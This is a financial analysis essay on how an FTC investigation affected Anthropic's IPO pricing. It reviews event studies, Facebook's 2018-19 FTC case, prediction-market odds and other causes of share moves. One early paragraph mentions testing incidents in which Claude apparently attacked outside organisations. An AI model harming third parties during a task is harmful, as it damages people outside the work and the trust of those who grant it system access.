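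Two other studies are more useful because they separate harm to customers from harm to outsiders. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) studied penalties that British financial regulators announced between 2001 and 2011. Reputational losses were almost nine times the fines when the misconduct hurt customers or investors, but there was no such effect when it hurt third parties. Similarly, in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that polluting companies lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, with little sign of further reputational damage.

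The known victims of Anthropic's testing incidents were mostly outside organisations. If the British pattern holds for AI companies, a finding about those incidents alone would do limited damage to the share price, while a finding that Anthropic misled its customers could do much more. One reason it might not hold is that a polluter's customers can usually keep using its products safely, whereas a business that gives Claude access to its own systems may see an attack on another organisation as a sign that those systems are at risk.

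In *The Effects of FTC Advertising Regulation*, Peltzman (1981) likewise found that companies the FTC accused of false advertising lost more market value than the agency's orders could plausibly have cost them. The evidence is old and concerns formal complaints, a stage the Anthropic investigation had not publicly reached.

All these studies are limited to investigations the market learned about, because researchers can't measure a reaction to the others. *Undisclosed SEC Investigations* (Blackburne, Kepler, Quinn and Taylor, 2021) uses records of all SEC investigations closed between 2000 and 2017, of which companies had initially disclosed only 19%. The investigations that reach the news may be unusually serious, in which case the published averages overstate the effect of a typical one.

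### Legal risk and the price of a new listing

A company can reduce its legal risk in an IPO by setting a low price, which limits both the chance of a Section 11 suit and the damages. In return, the company and any stockholders selling in the offering receive less money.

*Litigation Risk and IPO Underpricing* (Lowry and Shu, 2002) found evidence that companies with a higher risk of being sued set lower offering prices relative to the first day's trading. Nearly 6% of the companies that went public between 1988 and 1995 later faced lawsuits over their offerings, and payments to investors averaged 11% of the money raised.

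If those averages held for Anthropic, it would have a 6% chance of paying about $10.3 billion, which is 11% of $93.5 billion. The expected cost would be roughly $620 million, or 5 cents per outstanding share. This covers lawsuits over the offering for any reason, not just the FTC investigation.

Other researchers have doubted that low prices work as insurance against lawsuits. *IPO Underpricing and Insurance Against Legal Liability* (Drake and Vetsuypens, 1993) compared 93 companies sued over their IPOs with similar companies that were not. The two groups had similar first-day gains, which suggests that low prices had not protected the companies that were not sued. *Litigation Risk, Strategic Disclosure and the Underpricing of Initial Public Offerings* (Hanley and Hoberg, 2012) found that strong disclosure reduced the risk of every type of lawsuit studied, while a low price reduced only the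 risk of Section 11 suits. Fuller disclosure about the FTC would cost a company in Anthropic's position far less than lowering the price of each share by a dollar.

Anthropic's 17% first-day rise does not suggest an unusual discount for legal risk. The average first-day gain for US IPOs since 1980 is close to 19%, according to Jay Ritter's data. Very large offerings usually rise less than small ones, so 17% may have been high for an offering of this size. But Anthropic was selling a record amount of stock in a falling market, and that alone could explain a low offer price.

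### Facebook in 2018 and 2019

Facebook is the best-known case of stock market investors pricing in a large FTC investigation. The investigation followed reports in March 2018 that Cambridge Analytica had misused user data.

| Date | News | Change in Facebook's share price that day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 March 2018 | First trading day after the reports | −6.8% |
| 26 March 2018 | FTC confirms its investigation | +0.4% |
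| 26 July 2018 | Company has warned of slower growth | −19% |
| 25 April 2019 | Company has reported strong results and a likely FTC loss of $3 billion to $5 billion | +5.8% |
| 3 June 2019 | Press reports that the FTC may investigate competition at Facebook | −7.5% |
| 12 July 2019 | Press reports that the FTC has approved a settlement of about $5 billion | +1.8% |
| 24 July 2019 | FTC announces the settlement | +1.1% |

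Facebook's small rise on 26 March 2018 is misleading because the Nasdaq Composite, an index of US shares weighted towards technology, rose about 3.3% that day, almost 3 percentage points more than Facebook. For a company worth about $460 billion, that gap equals roughly $13 billion, more than twice the eventual penalty. Some of the gap may have come from other bad news about the data scandal. Investors also had some warning, because the press had reported an FTC inquiry six days earlier.

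Facebook's $5 billion penalty did no visible harm to its share price when it arrived in July 2019. The penalty came to about $1.75 a share, less than 1% of the price. Investors had known the likely amount since April, and the settlement removed the possibility of a worse outcome. The shares had regained their pre-scandal level by May 2018, then fell 19% in one day that July when the company warned that its growth would slow.

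Facebook's shares fell on 3 June 2019 after a report that the FTC might look into competition. The report hurt the shares much more than news of a record privacy fine did. A competition case could have led to limits on Facebook's business or even a break-up, so investors had more to lose than from a one-off payment. Other technology companies faced similar reports that day, so the exact effect on Facebook is hard to measure.

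Facebook, unlike Anthropic, was already under an FTC order, so the $5 billion penalty is less relevant to Anthropic's investors than how Facebook's shares moved. They fell on uncertainty about the business and rose when the cost became clear.

### Looking for the FTC's effect on Anthropic

An ordinary event study cannot measure how the FTC's three announcements affected Anthropic's share price, because all three came before the shares were listed. Shares in Anthropic's investors are a poor substitute. A 1% fall in Anthropic's value would have reduced the value of Amazon's claim by about $1.5 billion, too little to notice in the share price of a company worth trillions of dollars. The remaining evidence comes from prediction markets and talk about Anthropic's valuation.

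| FTC news | Available price evidence | Other news at about the same time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 September: FTC confirms the investigation | Talk of about $2 trillion both before and weeks after | Technology leaders had signed a White House AI accord the day before |
| 14 October: document demands | About five days later, bettors gave a 90% chance of a first-day value above $1.5 trillion | Eight states sued OpenAI |
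| 26 October: testimony demands | Prediction markets implied a fall of about 4%; three days later the reported price was still $2 trillion | The S-1 showed that growth had slowed |

The evidence for 30 September is the weakest. Ruberry notes the White House accord, which could have moved expectations in either direction. A valuation rounded to the nearest half-trillion dollars would also hide any effect of normal size. After a 3% fall of $60 billion, people would still have called a $2 trillion valuation "about $2 trillion".

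The best evidence on the effect of the document demands is in Duprey (2026), *Anthropic's $1.5 Trillion IPO Odds Just Collapsed to 28%*. About a month before the listing, and so a few days after the demands became public, Polymarket bettors put the chance of a first-day value above $1.5 trillion at 89.6%. They can't have thought the FTC had done serious damage.

The odds had fallen to 28% by the morning of 19 November, which Duprey attributes to confusion over which shares counted rather than to the FTC. Polymarket counted only outstanding shares, so the price would have had to rise about 36% on the first day for the company's value to reach $1.5 trillion. Some bettors had probably used the fully diluted value and corrected their mistake once the share count was public.

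Mowshowitz gives the only estimate for a single date, a 4% fall on 26 October, and attributes it to third-quarter revenue. That is the more likely cause, since revenue grew 45% in the quarter after more than doubling in the previous one. But the testimony demands became public the same day, and prediction markets cannot separate the two effects. The FTC news could have caused none of the fall, or a percentage point or two, but it is unlikely to have caused all of it because the slower growth was also important to investors.

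*Anthropic, Adding It Up: The Growth Gap* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) still used a reported price of $2 trillion on 29 October. The large drop in expectations therefore probably came after that date, when the FTC made no new public announcement but several other things went wrong.

### The rival causes

The first was Anthropic's third-quarter accounts, filed on 2 November. The company had made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but lost $567 million in the third, on revenue of $16.96 billion. According to Rijo, the company attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs more than capacity booked years ahead, and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The cost of computing is the more lasting concern for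 investors, because Anthropic needs more computing power to keep growing.

Then AI shares fell sharply. Nolan reports that the Nasdaq dropped 5.5% in the week of the midterm elections, when Democratic gains raised fears of stricter regulation and closer scrutiny of data centres. The board of Nvidia, a supplier and investor, added to the anxiety by opening an investigation involving the company's chief executive. Rising interest rates made future profits and new data centres less attractive.

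Fear of regulation, one cause of the sell-off, overlaps with the FTC investigation. An investor worried about tougher AI rules might have seen the investigation as an early example. But the elections affected the whole industry, and shares also fell at companies that had received no FTC demand, so it would be wrong to attribute Anthropic's part of the fall to the investigation.

Demand recovered during the roadshow. AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026) reports that Anthropic increased the size of its offering by about 19% and still sold the shares above the price range. Investors who feared a serious outcome from the FTC would have been unlikely to take more shares at a higher price. They may still have valued each share a few cents, or even a dollar, lower because of the investigation and thought $83 was cheap.

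The shares have since moved by far more than any reasonable estimate of the FTC's effect. On the first day they rose 17% while the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). Five days later they closed below their IPO price of $83. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a wider fall in technology shares and concern about AI valuations, and does not mention the FTC. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) says the cause was not immediately clear. In *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, Dina (2026) reports that one analyst called the fall "the real price discovery", meaning that the market was only now working out what the shares were worth.

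From that close to 4 December the price rose by about $38, roughly a hundred times what a $5 billion penalty would cost per share if it were certain. Index funds may have contributed to the rise, because they must buy the stock regardless of their view of the FTC. BNN Bloomberg cites an estimate that they could buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year. No prominent news of the investigation appeared in those seven trading days, so the rise cannot be a response to a new development in it.

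Now that the shares trade daily, the next FTC announcement will allow a proper event study, but a small effect will still be hard to detect. If the shares normally move about 5% a day relative to the market, researchers would need an unexplained move of roughly 10% to be reasonably confident that the news had caused it. A complaint that threatened sales of Claude might cause a move that large, but another round of document demands probably would not.
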